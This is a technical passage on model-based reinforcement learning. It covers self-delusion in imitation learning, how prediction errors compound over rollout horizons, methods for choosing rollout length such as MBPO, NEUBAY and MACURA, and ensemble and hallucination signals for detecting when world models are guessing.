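Ortega and colleagues tested whether repeated play corrects the delusion, using five slot machines. One machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. Their expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that doesn't know which machine is best imitates this expert for twenty rounds, using its own past choices in one of the two ways.

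Suppose the agent picks machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is a poor machine than if it is the best (0.75 against 0.25), so the agent should cut the odds on machine 3, compared with any other machine, to a third. But an agent that conditions on its own choice also counts that choice as evidence, because an expert would be six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it were the best (0.6 against 0.1). The odds are therefore multiplied by 6 × ⅓ = 2, so the agent doubles the odds on the machine it just played each time it loses.

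In one of the three runs with conditioning, the agent played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another it mostly played machine 2, and in the third it found machine 1. In all three runs with intervening, the agent tried several machines first and mainly played machine 1 by the end. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the factor of 2 follows from the setup. The conditioning agent collects and uses new data, but the data do not break the loop because it counts its own choice as evidence along with every result.

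The problem disappears when there is no hidden confounder, that is, when nothing unrecorded influenced both the expert's choices and the results. If the network's input includes the prize's location, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because the expert's choice adds no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small wherever observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, a robot that imitates a driver from camera images may have little trouble on an empty road, but more if the driver was also listening to traffic reports.

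People who write text usually know things that the text doesn't state, so language models learn from confounded records. When a model answers a question, the words it has produced are its own actions, but it processes them the same way as words written by anyone else. "How language agents come to treat predictions as facts" covers the errors that result in an agent's context.

### Training a model on its own behaviour

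Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert to be available during training. The network chooses an action, the expert then reveals what it would have done, and the network learns to predict the expert's answer. The game continues from the network's own action, so the network trains on histories in which its past actions give no evidence of facts hidden from it. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because once the network's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the dataset contains every possible sequence.

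Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that feedback from the environment can correct the fault instead. They call the fault auto-suggestive delusion, following Ortega and colleagues, and propose training the model further (fine-tuning it) on records of what it did and what happened. The prize-and-frog game shows why this should work. When the network opens boxes at random, half of them contain frogs. In the new records, the choice of a box is no evidence about the prize, so conditioning on that choice gives a one-half probability of finding the prize, the same as intervening.

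Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches stay the same, while those for the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, but the model can learn only the fixed part. Because the experts always succeeded after setting the last five switches, the model learned to expect the same when it set them. The researchers then let the model play, labeled its failed attempts and trained it on them. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of an open lock with the true one, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773.

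After fine-tuning, the model opened the lock in 17.1% of games, about as often as before (16.3%). Fine-tuning taught it that it might fail but could not provide the missing part of the code. The expert data still helped, since a model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

The effect of learning from new records depends on what they contain. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is added to its later training text, the model will only confirm its own delusions. The padlock model also learned from its own output, but each attempt was labelled with whether the lock had opened.

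Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses as if somebody less competent will make its later moves. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds win for certain, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who pick at random. The probability that such a player starts with a diamond and wins is ½ × ¼ = ⅛, and the probability that they start with a heart and win is ½ × ½ = ¼. So one third of the winners started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart.

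A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would always pick two more and win. Every winner who started with a diamond did so, and the model would copy them, so its first move takes into account later mistakes that it would not make.

Retraining on its own winning games also fixes this. In its own games, a diamond start always wins and a heart start wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, 4:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges on an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the game has a fixed length, success is all-or-nothing, and the first policy gives every action some chance of being chosen.

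When the model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of fine-tuning raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. The measured incoherence dipped and then rose again, which is consistent with the theorem because it applies only in the limit. All of these experiments used small networks and simple games.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, later simulated a system in which a hidden confounder influences both actions and results. As they raised the confounder's strength from 0 to 1, the squared error of a model that learned from observed sequences grew from 0.043 to 16.309, while that of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040. In a separate test, the causal model's advantage fell from 0.254 to 0.132 as the data revealed more about the confounder. These results agree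 with the claim that the problem vanishes without a hidden confounder, although the simulation follows the assumptions of the theory it tests.

Their results with language-model agents are harder to interpret. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, their full system succeeded in 49.6% of tasks, compared with 37.3% for an agent with a sequence-based world model and 41.8% for one with no world model. An agent given the true causal structure but not the rest of the system succeeded in only 42.5%, so causal knowledge alone cannot explain the full system's advantage. The full system also checks an action's requirements before taking it and compares the result with its prediction afterwards.

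*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" more broadly, for false answers that a model gives with high confidence. Fine-tuning and self-reflection had limited success in reducing these answers, and checking against outside sources looked more promising. The experiments mostly used factual questions. A model answering such questions does not act and so has no results to learn from, which makes the experiments a poor test of Douglas and colleagues' argument.

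### When reality corrects the agent

Like the robot that rams a locked door, the BorderWorld agent collects evidence against its model each time it tries to walk into the border and doesn't move. If the model learns from these attempts, it will stop predicting that the agent enters the border, so the false value there will stop spreading to real states. The border cell can then keep its wrong value indefinitely without doing harm.

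Aminmansour and colleagues tested this in the three standard tasks by updating the model every 32 steps while the agent acted. In Cartpole, the methods' results moved closer together, but in Catcher and Puddleworld the methods that learn from simulated states still did worse than the multi-step backward method. Correcting the model takes time, and the agent chooses badly in the meantime. If the agent has stopped collecting data, the model isn't corrected. Aminmansour and colleagues also suggest that as the model improves in one region, it may get worse in another and produce new false states there.

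Low values are harder to correct than high ones because the agent avoids states it rates poorly. Suppose the 10 in the earlier example were −10. Imagined updates would then pull the real state's estimate towards −9, and if another route looked worth 0.5, the agent would take it. It would make no more real visits to the better state, so no real updates would balance the imagined ones, and the estimate would settle at −9 instead of the −8.1 that one real update in eleven would have given. The model wouldn't improve there either, because it would get no new data. An agent that sometimes tries actions it rates poorly could discover the mistake, but in the physical world some of those actions are as bad as the agent estimates.

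Even when the environment contradicts a prediction, the agent may fail to use the result. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases in ALFWorld in which a language-model agent ignored something it had just observed, such as a knife on a table when it was looking for a knife. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact at three moments and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. Before the action, it leaned neither way. After issuing the action but before receiving the result, it leaned strongly towards a wrong answer. The result then moved it slightly towards the right answer, but not enough to change its answer.

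Adding a plain statement of the true situation to the agent's context did change the answer, and the agents then succeeded more often, so they could evidently use the information. The pattern looks like self-delusion, since issuing the action was enough to produce the false belief, though Wang and colleagues did not test whether a hidden confounder caused it. They chose these cases because the agent had ignored an observation, so their measurements do not show how common the fault is.

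Some of these agents had learned from the results of their own actions through reinforcement learning, and they showed the same pattern. Such training, which is close to what Douglas and colleagues recommend, evidently does not remove every case. Wang and colleagues had more success with a routine in which the agent writes down what it expects, compares this with what it observes and revises its description of the situation. Success rates rose in every comparison they report, by 0.7 to 31.6 percentage points, with the largest gains among small models trained to follow the routine.

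## Choosing how far ahead to imagine

An agent can correct its predictions against observations only after it has acted, but it must choose how many steps to imagine before it acts. Imagining more steps lets it account for more distant rewards, but also gives errors more time to grow. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this trade-off between cumulative error and shortsighted decisions one of the fundamental limitations of the field.

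The rollout horizon, which limits how far ahead the agent imagines, is different from the effective horizon, which depends only on the discount factor γ. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps can stop its rollouts after five and estimate the later rewards with a value function. Much of the disagreement about rollout length is about how far the agent can trust that estimate.

### How a small error grows

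Suppose a rollout starts from an observed state and each prediction adds an error of at most ε. The error already present carries over to the next step, multiplied by a factor L that depends on how the environment responds to small differences. If eₕ is the largest possible error after h steps, then

eₕ₊₁ = L·eₕ + ε.

Starting from e₀ = 0, the errors are ε, then ε(1 + L), then ε(1 + L + L²), and after H steps the series adds up to

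ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εH if L = 1.

L is below 1 where the environment wipes out differences, as a door with a spring does by closing from any angle. For a robot rolling along a corridor, L is about 1, because a robot misplaced by two centimetres stays misplaced by two centimetres. In balancing tasks L is above 1, since a pole that leans slightly too far leans further with every step. With ε = 0.01, the three cases soon separate:

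| Steps imagined | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

The value of a better model also depends on L. Suppose the task tolerates an error of up to 0.1. With L = 1, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 extends the usable rollout from 10 steps to 100. With L = 1.1, the same improvement extends it only from 7 steps to 25. With L = 0.9, even the original model's error never exceeds 0.1.

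This is a worst case, in which every new error pushes the same way. With L = 1 and independent errors of typical size 0.01, the total after 50 steps would typically be about 0.07 instead of 0.5. The formula can also be too optimistic, because it holds ε fixed, while one-step errors grow when a rollout drifts into unfamiliar states. L also varies from state to state. Fan and Ramadge give the example of a robot at the edge of stability. A nudge to its leg barely changes its state, but the robot may fall and lose a lot of reward.

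### Training a model on its own predictions

World models usually learn to predict the next state from an observed state and an action. In a rollout, however, the model has to continue from its own slightly wrong predictions, which were not in its training data. In papers from 2014 and 2016, Erik Talvitie proposed also training the model on its own outputs, so that it learns to return from a wrong prediction towards the true sequence. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists this as an alternative to its own approach of keeping rollouts short. But according to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), self-correcting models and similar designs take substantial extra effort to train, and the best results have often come from simpler models that learn one step at a time.

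Anyone who trains a model on rollouts must also choose how long those rollouts should be. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied this choice with about six million recorded steps of a simulated four-legged robot. Their model received 32 steps of history and then predicted up to 32 more, each from its own previous output. One version always trained on 32-step rollouts, and another switched to 8-step rollouts after a short warm-up. A third, adaptive version stopped each rollout once five prediction networks disagreed by more than a set amount, so training began with short rollouts and moved on to longer ones.

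| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the data, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1. The last column shows how many training steps each version needed to match the first version's 32-step accuracy. The adaptive version needed about 72% fewer. The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160, so a designer who tested only over 32 steps would have picked the wrong model for long rollouts.

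The benefit came from the order of rollout lengths used in training. When Zymla and colleagues replayed the same sequence of lengths without measuring uncertainty, the model became just as accurate, so measuring uncertainty was only a way to find a good schedule without manual tuning. They also trained policies inside the adaptive model and a fixed-length one and saw no clear difference, so the gain in long-range prediction has yet to produce a better agent.

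### A horizon with a guarantee

The safe-horizon theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an effective horizon over which an agent can safely plan when the model's one-step error is known. The paper defines exploitation by ranking reversals, in which the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. The theorem counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than a tolerance τ in reality and the other is better by more than τ in the model.

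It measures one-step error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the handle opens the real door 95% of the time and the model predicts 94%, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than τ can then occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

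H(τ, δ) = ½[(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)].

With δ = 0.01 and τ = 1, this gives ½(2 + √400) = 11. With δ = 0.0001, it gives ½(2 + √40,000) = 101. A simpler but slightly stricter rule, √(τ/δ), gives 10 and 100.

On these figures, a model a hundred times as accurate supports a horizon only about nine times as long. But a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the highest possible value grows too. A reversal of 1 is a loss of one eleventh of that maximum at a horizon of 11, but only one part in 101 at a horizon of 101. Solving the formula for τ gives the largest possible reversal at effective horizon H:

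δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)).

If the designer accepts a loss of one eleventh of the maximum in both cases, the better model supports a horizon of 1,001 steps. With the worse model, the effective horizon of 100 that many agents use (γ = 0.99) allows a reversal of about 50, half the maximum. The bound is tight, so no one can improve it without further assumptions.

Two features of δ make the theorem hard to apply to a learned model. It is a worst case over every state and action, so one state where the model is completely wrong sets δ to 1 and shrinks the safe horizon to 1 + τ, even if the agent never goes there. It is also measured in total variation, which does not depend on how far apart the predicted and actual states are. If a robot's movements are deterministic and the model places it a millimetre off, the predicted and actual distributions do not overlap and δ is again 1. The theorem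 covers only finitely many states, which avoids some of this difficulty but means that it does not apply to most robots.

It is still useful for deciding which way to adjust γ. A designer with a poor model can lower γ, and the paper notes that this agrees with a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and others, who recommended a shorter effective horizon when data are scarce. But a lower γ also makes the robot shortsighted. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 thirty steps away is worth only 0.04 now, so the robot has little reason to set off for a distant door.

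### Short rollouts from real states

Shortening the rollout instead of the effective horizon avoids that drawback, and was the standard advice for several years. The advice owed much to MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019. An MBPO agent acts in the real environment, trains its model on the results, and then starts many short rollouts from states recorded at any point in an episode. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts, and Dyna's single imagined steps are the shortest kind. Branching lets an agent practise the last ten steps of a thousand-step task without first imagining the other 990.

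On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to match the performance that a leading method without a model reached after 3 million. Janner and colleagues then varied the rollout length on a one-legged hopping robot. The best schedule began with one step and rose gradually to 15. Keeping every rollout to one step retained much of the benefit, and they found this simple approach surprisingly hard to beat. At 200 steps, the predictions were still accurate enough to learn from, but the agent did worse than with shorter rollouts. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

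The short rollouts also gave the agent little opportunity to exploit the model's errors. Predicted and real returns were highly correlated for the hopping robot, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns.

Janner and colleagues' theory took three attempts to arrive at the same advice. Their first bound assumes that the agent imagines whole episodes, and its penalty for model error grows with the square of the effective horizon. The second covers branched rollouts of k steps, but taken literally it recommends k = 0, which means not using the model at all. They traced this to an overly pessimistic assumption about how fast the model gets worse as the policy changes. The third bound drops that assumption and limits how far the real return can fall below the return of the branched rollouts to

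2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m/(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest possible reward. The policy error ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, as the largest total variation distance between their action probabilities in any state. The model error ε_m is the model's one-step error, averaged over the states that the current policy reaches and taken at the worst time step.

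The first two terms add up to γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)². They arise because a branch starts where the old policy went, which may not be where the new policy would go. As the branch gets longer, the new policy has more influence on where it leads, so the mismatch at the start matters less. The last term grows with the length of the branch because every imagined step adds model error.

Lengthening the branch from k to k + 1 steps changes the bracket by (ε_m − γᵏε_π)/(1 − γ), so one more step is worthwhile as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. Since −ln γ is close to 1 − γ when γ is near 1, the best length is

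k* ≈ ln(ε_π/ε_m)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, a model error of 0.05 gives a k* of about 69, and a model error of 0.09 gives about 11. Once the model error reaches 0.1, k* is 0, meaning no imagined steps.

The formula requires a precise estimate of ε_m because a small change in it can greatly change the result. That estimate is hard to get, since training controls the model's error on data from the old policy, and ε_m here is the error under the new one. Janner and colleagues approximated the error under the new policy by measuring how quickly the error rose as the policy moved away from the data. It rose more slowly in models trained on more data, which is a reason to lengthen rollouts as the agent gathers experience.

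The bound is also extremely loose. In the example with a k* of 69 and rewards of at most 1, it guarantees only that the real return is no more than about 1,690 below the predicted one, even though no return can exceed 100. The formula shows which way to adjust the rollout length when one of the errors changes, but its numbers are not suitable as actual settings.

Fan and Ramadge object that the bound applies only to environments with random transitions, while the experiments used deterministic ones. This objection is serious because, as with the safe-horizon theorem, almost any error in a deterministic environment makes the total variation distance 1. They also object that the bound favours long branches when the model is nearly perfect, even though errors accumulate with length. In their own analysis, which covers both kinds of environment, short branches are always better.

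Later evidence has weakened the second objection. A perfect model adds no errors, however long the rollout, and Sims and colleagues' walking robot failed with a perfect model because its rollouts were too short.

### The case for long rollouts

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained agents on rollouts of several hundred steps. Their method, NEUBAY, learns only from fixed recordings, without acting in the real environment during training. Most methods for this setting combine short rollouts with a penalty on unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues removed the penalty because it also steers the agent away from good actions that are rare in the recordings. Without it, they found that short rollouts led to severe overestimates of value.

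An agent that updates its values along an imagined rollout of H steps in effect moves the value of the starting state towards

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴQ,

where the r̂ are predicted rewards and Q is the agent's own value estimate for the last imagined state. Any error in Q reaches the starting state multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, a 5-step rollout passes on 95% of the error, a 64-step rollout 53% and a 256-step rollout 8%. If Q is 50 too high, the starting state's target is therefore too high by 47.5, 26 or 4. With short rollouts, bootstrapping spreads the inflated values, and no real rewards arrive to correct them.

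NEUBAY has no fixed limit on length short of the end of the episode. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement among 100 models and stops a rollout when this exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the recordings. In 21 of the 23 tasks with thousand-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues then tried stricter limits. Average scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, were as follows:

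| Rollout stops when uncertainty exceeds | Walking and running, D4RL recordings | Walking and running, NeoRL recordings | Robotic arm | Ant in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level in the recordings | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

The last two columns leave out tasks on which the agent scored zero. If each step had an independent one-in-ten chance of exceeding a limit set at the 90th percentile, the average rollout would end after ten steps. With this limit, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the value estimates far exceeded what the agents achieved. The limit did much less harm on the maze tasks, where rewards are sparse.

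Long rollouts also needed a more stable model. Each NEUBAY model predicts the change from one state to the next and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the start grows at most linearly with the number of steps. In tests on a running robot, a model without layer normalisation predicted states that grew out of control after about ten steps. The limit does not make the predictions correct, but it prevents the runaway growth in the L = 1.1 column. Reducing the number of models from 100 to 5 lowered the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 65.9.

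Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY was competitive with the leading methods but did not beat them overall. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best rival, and 28.8 on the full set of maze tasks, against 64.9 for the best rival that uses a model. It had the highest score on seven datasets. Its performance depended largely on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of the 15 with a narrow range of behaviour. On one narrow dataset for the hopping robot, restoring a penalty on uncertain predictions raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts therefore help protect against false values, but they may not be enough on narrow data.

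### Stopping where the model is unreliable

MBPO's schedule gives every rollout the same length at a given stage of training, as if the model were equally accurate everywhere. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should ask where to trust a model, not when. Their method, MACURA, stops a rollout when an ensemble of networks' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. For example, a rollout can continue along a familiar corridor but stops when it reaches an unexplored room.

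MACURA sets the threshold from the disagreement after the first imagined step, where the model is still close to real data. It takes the 95th percentile of those values, averages it over the rounds of rollouts so far, and multiplies it by a scaling factor that the designer chooses for each task. On a simulated humanoid robot, a large factor destabilised learning, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to model exploitation. A small factor, which sets a stricter limit, also destabilised learning, even though the agent kept collecting real data. The researchers suspect that the few short rollouts it allowed were so similar that the value networks overfitted to them.

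MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most tasks, particularly with the more complicated robots. Part of this advantage came from better exploration, because MACURA added random variation to its real actions and MBPO, in the main comparison, did not. Without that variation, MACURA performed substantially worse on the humanoid.

A threshold on each step cannot catch small errors that add up, so MACURA also ends every rollout after ten steps. Infoprop, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers, replaces this cap with a limit on the total information lost. It estimates the loss at each step as the uncertainty about the real next state that remains once the model's prediction is known, counting only uncertainty from model error. A rollout stops if one step loses too much information or if the total loss exceeds the limit. The researchers set that limit at 100 times the loss of a very precise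 step, defined as the first percentile of losses on real data. If each step lost five times as much as that precise step, the rollout would end after about 20 steps.

On the hopping robot, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and 10 for MACURA, and its imagined states still matched the real ones more closely than theirs did. It learned as well as MACURA or better on several tasks. However, even accurate imagined data can be hard for the rest of the agent to learn from. On the humanoid, learning was unstable. The researchers think the value networks probably overfitted and lost their ability to learn from new data, and they point out that long rollouts can abruptly change the mix of training data.

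An agent can also keep uncertain steps and learn less from them. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) gives each imagined step the weight 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the spread of the predictions from seven models, so a step with σ = 4 counts a fifth as much as one with σ = 0. On a humanoid running task, performance improved as the rollout horizon increased from 1 to 4 and then to 6 steps, and it held steady at 8. Without the weights, the agent learned more slowly and at first did worse than an agent with no model.

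Weighting limits a false value only where real experience competes with it. In the earlier example, ten imagined updates towards 9 for every real one towards 1 left the estimate near 8.3. If each imagined update counts for a fifth, the estimate settles at

(10 × 0.2 × 9 + 1) / (10 × 0.2 + 1) ≈ 6.3.

If the agent never visits the state, no real update moves the estimate the other way, so it still reaches 9, only more slowly. WIMLE's agents kept acting in the real environment, so its results do not show how well weighting would work with fixed recordings.

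Aghabozorgi and colleagues also changed how the model handles several possible outcomes. If a handle sometimes opens the door and sometimes sticks, a model trained to predict the average will predict a half-open door, which never occurs. Later predictions then build on this impossible state. Their model generates several candidate outcomes from random numbers, and only the one closest to what happened is used for training, so different random numbers come to produce different realistic outcomes. On the same running task, it clearly beat a conventional model with the same weighting. WIMLE did well across 40 tasks, solving 8 of 14 in one humanoid benchmark where its two main rivals solved 4 and 5. But its rollouts never exceeded eight steps, and the researchers still chose the horizon separately for each task.

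### What takes over when the rollout stops

The results for short and long rollouts conflict less than they appear to. The sensible length depends on whether the model's next prediction or the value estimate that would replace it is worse at the point where the rollout stops.

A simple calculation makes the comparison exact. Let b be the error in the next predicted reward and B the error in the value estimate, and suppose that both push the target upwards and that B is about the same one step later. Stopping after H steps contributes an error of γᴴB. Imagining one more step replaces this with γᴴb + γᴴ⁺¹B, which is smaller if

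b < (1 − γ)B.

With γ = 0.99 and a value estimate that is 50 too high, another imagined step helps as long as its predicted reward is off by less than 0.5. If the estimate is only 1 too high, the predicted reward must be off by less than 0.01. Reward error tends to grow as the rollout drifts, so with most models another step eventually stops helping, and this happens sooner when the value estimates are accurate.

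An MBPO agent keeps acting, so real rewards limit the errors in its values. It gains little from a long rollout, and a fixed length of 200 steps makes it continue even where the model is unreliable. NEUBAY cannot correct its values by acting, so B can become very large. Its stopping rule keeps b small by ending rollouts in unfamiliar places. In the extreme case, Sims and colleagues' perfect model, b is zero and every further step helps, which is why stopping after ten steps did such damage. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing one difference between MBPO and NEUBAY at a time, but it fits the failures of both long and short rollouts.

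Agents that search at the moment of decision face the same choice. Without a value estimate at the end, the search treats everything beyond its last step as worth nothing, so a robot that searches ten steps ahead has no reason to approach a door twelve steps away. With an estimate, the search can be short, but the agent may prefer plans that end in states the estimate overrates. Agents that search this way can at least discard their rollouts and observe the world again, as "Choosing how often to observe again while acting" explains.

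### Setting the horizon in practice

For a designer with a learned model and some real recordings, this evidence supports the following order of work:

1. **Plot the model's error against rollout length.** Start from many recorded states, feed the model the recorded actions, and compare its predictions with what happened, out to the longest rollout the agent might use. A curve that levels off or rises in a straight line leaves room for long rollouts, while one that keeps getting steeper sets a limit that a better model will extend only slightly. Repeat the test with recordings of the latest policy, which may go where the model has little data.

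2. **Establish whether the agent will keep collecting real experience.** If it will, begin with one-step rollouts from recorded states and lengthen them only while real returns improve. If it has to learn from fixed recordings, short rollouts are safe only with some other protection against false values, such as Sims and colleagues' cautious estimates or the penalties in "Detecting when the model is guessing, and limiting the damage". Without such protection, start with long rollouts.

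3. **Let uncertainty end each rollout.** Take the threshold from the model's uncertainty on real data, so that it suits the task. MACURA's 95th percentile, with a scaling factor and a cap of ten steps, is a reasonable start for an agent that keeps acting, and the highest level in the recordings for one that does not. For rollouts much longer than ten steps, limit the accumulated uncertainty as well.

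4. **Check the values for signs of a bad cut.** No value can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, and the average estimate on recorded states should be close to the returns the agent really gets. If the estimates are far too high although the predicted rewards are accurate, lengthen the rollouts or make the estimates more cautious. If the predicted rewards themselves are too high, tighten the threshold.

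5. **Lower γ if neither change helps.** This reduces the effect of both kinds of error, and Ni and colleagues recommend it when overestimation persists. Check first how far away the important rewards are, because a robot that barely values a door thirty steps away may never learn to reach it.

6. **Reserve some real trials for the final choice.** Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment, and they leave tuning from recordings alone to future work. A designer who cannot run such trials should expect worse results than the published scores.

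## Detecting when the model is guessing, and limiting the damage

A world model returns a next state for any input, and nothing in the prediction shows whether the model was trained on a thousand similar examples or none. Any rule that stops a rollout where the model is unreliable therefore needs a separate warning signal. An agent can also use the signal to avoid a plan, reject a predicted state or decide where to collect data.

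### What disagreement measures

The usual way to detect guessing is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same prediction task from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks make nearly the same prediction where recordings are plentiful, because the data constrain them. Where recordings are scarce, the predictions spread out, because each depends on the network's starting weights and how it happens to generalise. This spread is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

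Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, measure it as the variance of K predictions,

u(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where fₖ is the prediction of network k and f̄ is the average. Suppose five networks predict how many degrees a door will open. For a familiar door they might predict 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92, which gives a variance of 2.5. For an unfamiliar one they might predict 0, 20, 55, 85 and 90, which gives about 1,560.

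Five networks are often enough. In a driving simulator, Liu and colleagues' agent did better with five than with three, but seven or ten added little. Training each network on a different random sample of the data made no clear difference, so the random starting weights provided enough variety.

Noise in the world is another kind of uncertainty, and more data cannot remove it. Suppose a handle sticks half the time, so that the door opens either 90 degrees or not at all. As data accumulate, networks that minimise squared error will all converge on the average, 45 degrees, and their disagreement will shrink towards zero, even though each outcome remains unpredictable. A network that also predicts the spread of outcomes will still predict a standard deviation of 45 degrees. An agent that mistakes this noise for a lack of data may avoid the door indefinitely or, if it is looking for things to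 learn, keep trying the handle.

Agreement is no guarantee of accuracy either, since the door never stops at 45 degrees.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Each network's prediction is the truth plus an error b that all the networks share and an individual error eₖ. The average prediction also contains b, so b cancels when the variance formula subtracts the average. Disagreement between the networks therefore measures only their individual errors.

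If a robot's recordings contain only unlocked doors, all five networks may predict that a locked door will open about 90 degrees. The door stays shut, so they are wrong by about 90 degrees, yet the variance of their predictions is still about 2.5. Adding networks does not help, and adding recordings of unlocked doors makes them agree more closely. Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction when the sensors miss a cause, such as a lock the camera can't see, or when the networks share a design that can't represent the real outcome. High disagreement is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but trusting one because the networks agree is much less justified.

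### Three kinds of hallucination

Large models that generate video are expensive to train several times, so a way to tell from a single model when it is guessing would be useful. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for one. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games, with every action and reward recorded. They trained a 350-million-parameter model of the Dreamer 4 type on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

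Like the other Dreamer models, it makes its predictions in compressed codes, and it can turn these codes back into pictures. Hansen and Wang found three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual:** the compression step already misrepresents the scene. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalised:** the predicted future hardly depends on the action. The video looks plausible, but a planner cannot use it to compare actions.
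- **Scene-diverging:** the rollout arrives at an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang then built three signals that need no labels or extra training. The first turns a predicted code into a picture, compresses the picture again and measures how far the new code is from the original. A code for an impossible scene tends to change in this process. The model produces each frame by removing noise in several passes, and the second signal measures how much the model's estimate of the finished frame still changes between the later passes. The third repeats a prediction from different random noise and measures the variance of the results. They divide each signal by the amount of movement because fast-moving scenes raise all three.

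On 9,000 held-back sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the rollout, so a higher signal went with a worse rollout. They measured quality as the improvement in image accuracy over a baseline that simply repeats the last frame. They also tested how well the signals pick out two faults. The numbers below give the probability that a measure ranks a random case with the fault above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

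| Measure | Model ignores actions | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Movement between passes | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across random noise | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of movement in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of movement alone predicts divergence about as well as the three signals do. This may be because a rollout counts as diverging if it is no better than repeating the last frame, a baseline that is very hard to beat in a nearly still scene. Dividing by movement also makes the signals large in still scenes, so part of the 0.80 correlation may reflect the amount of movement rather than the model's errors. The signals have a clearer advantage over movement in detecting ignored actions.

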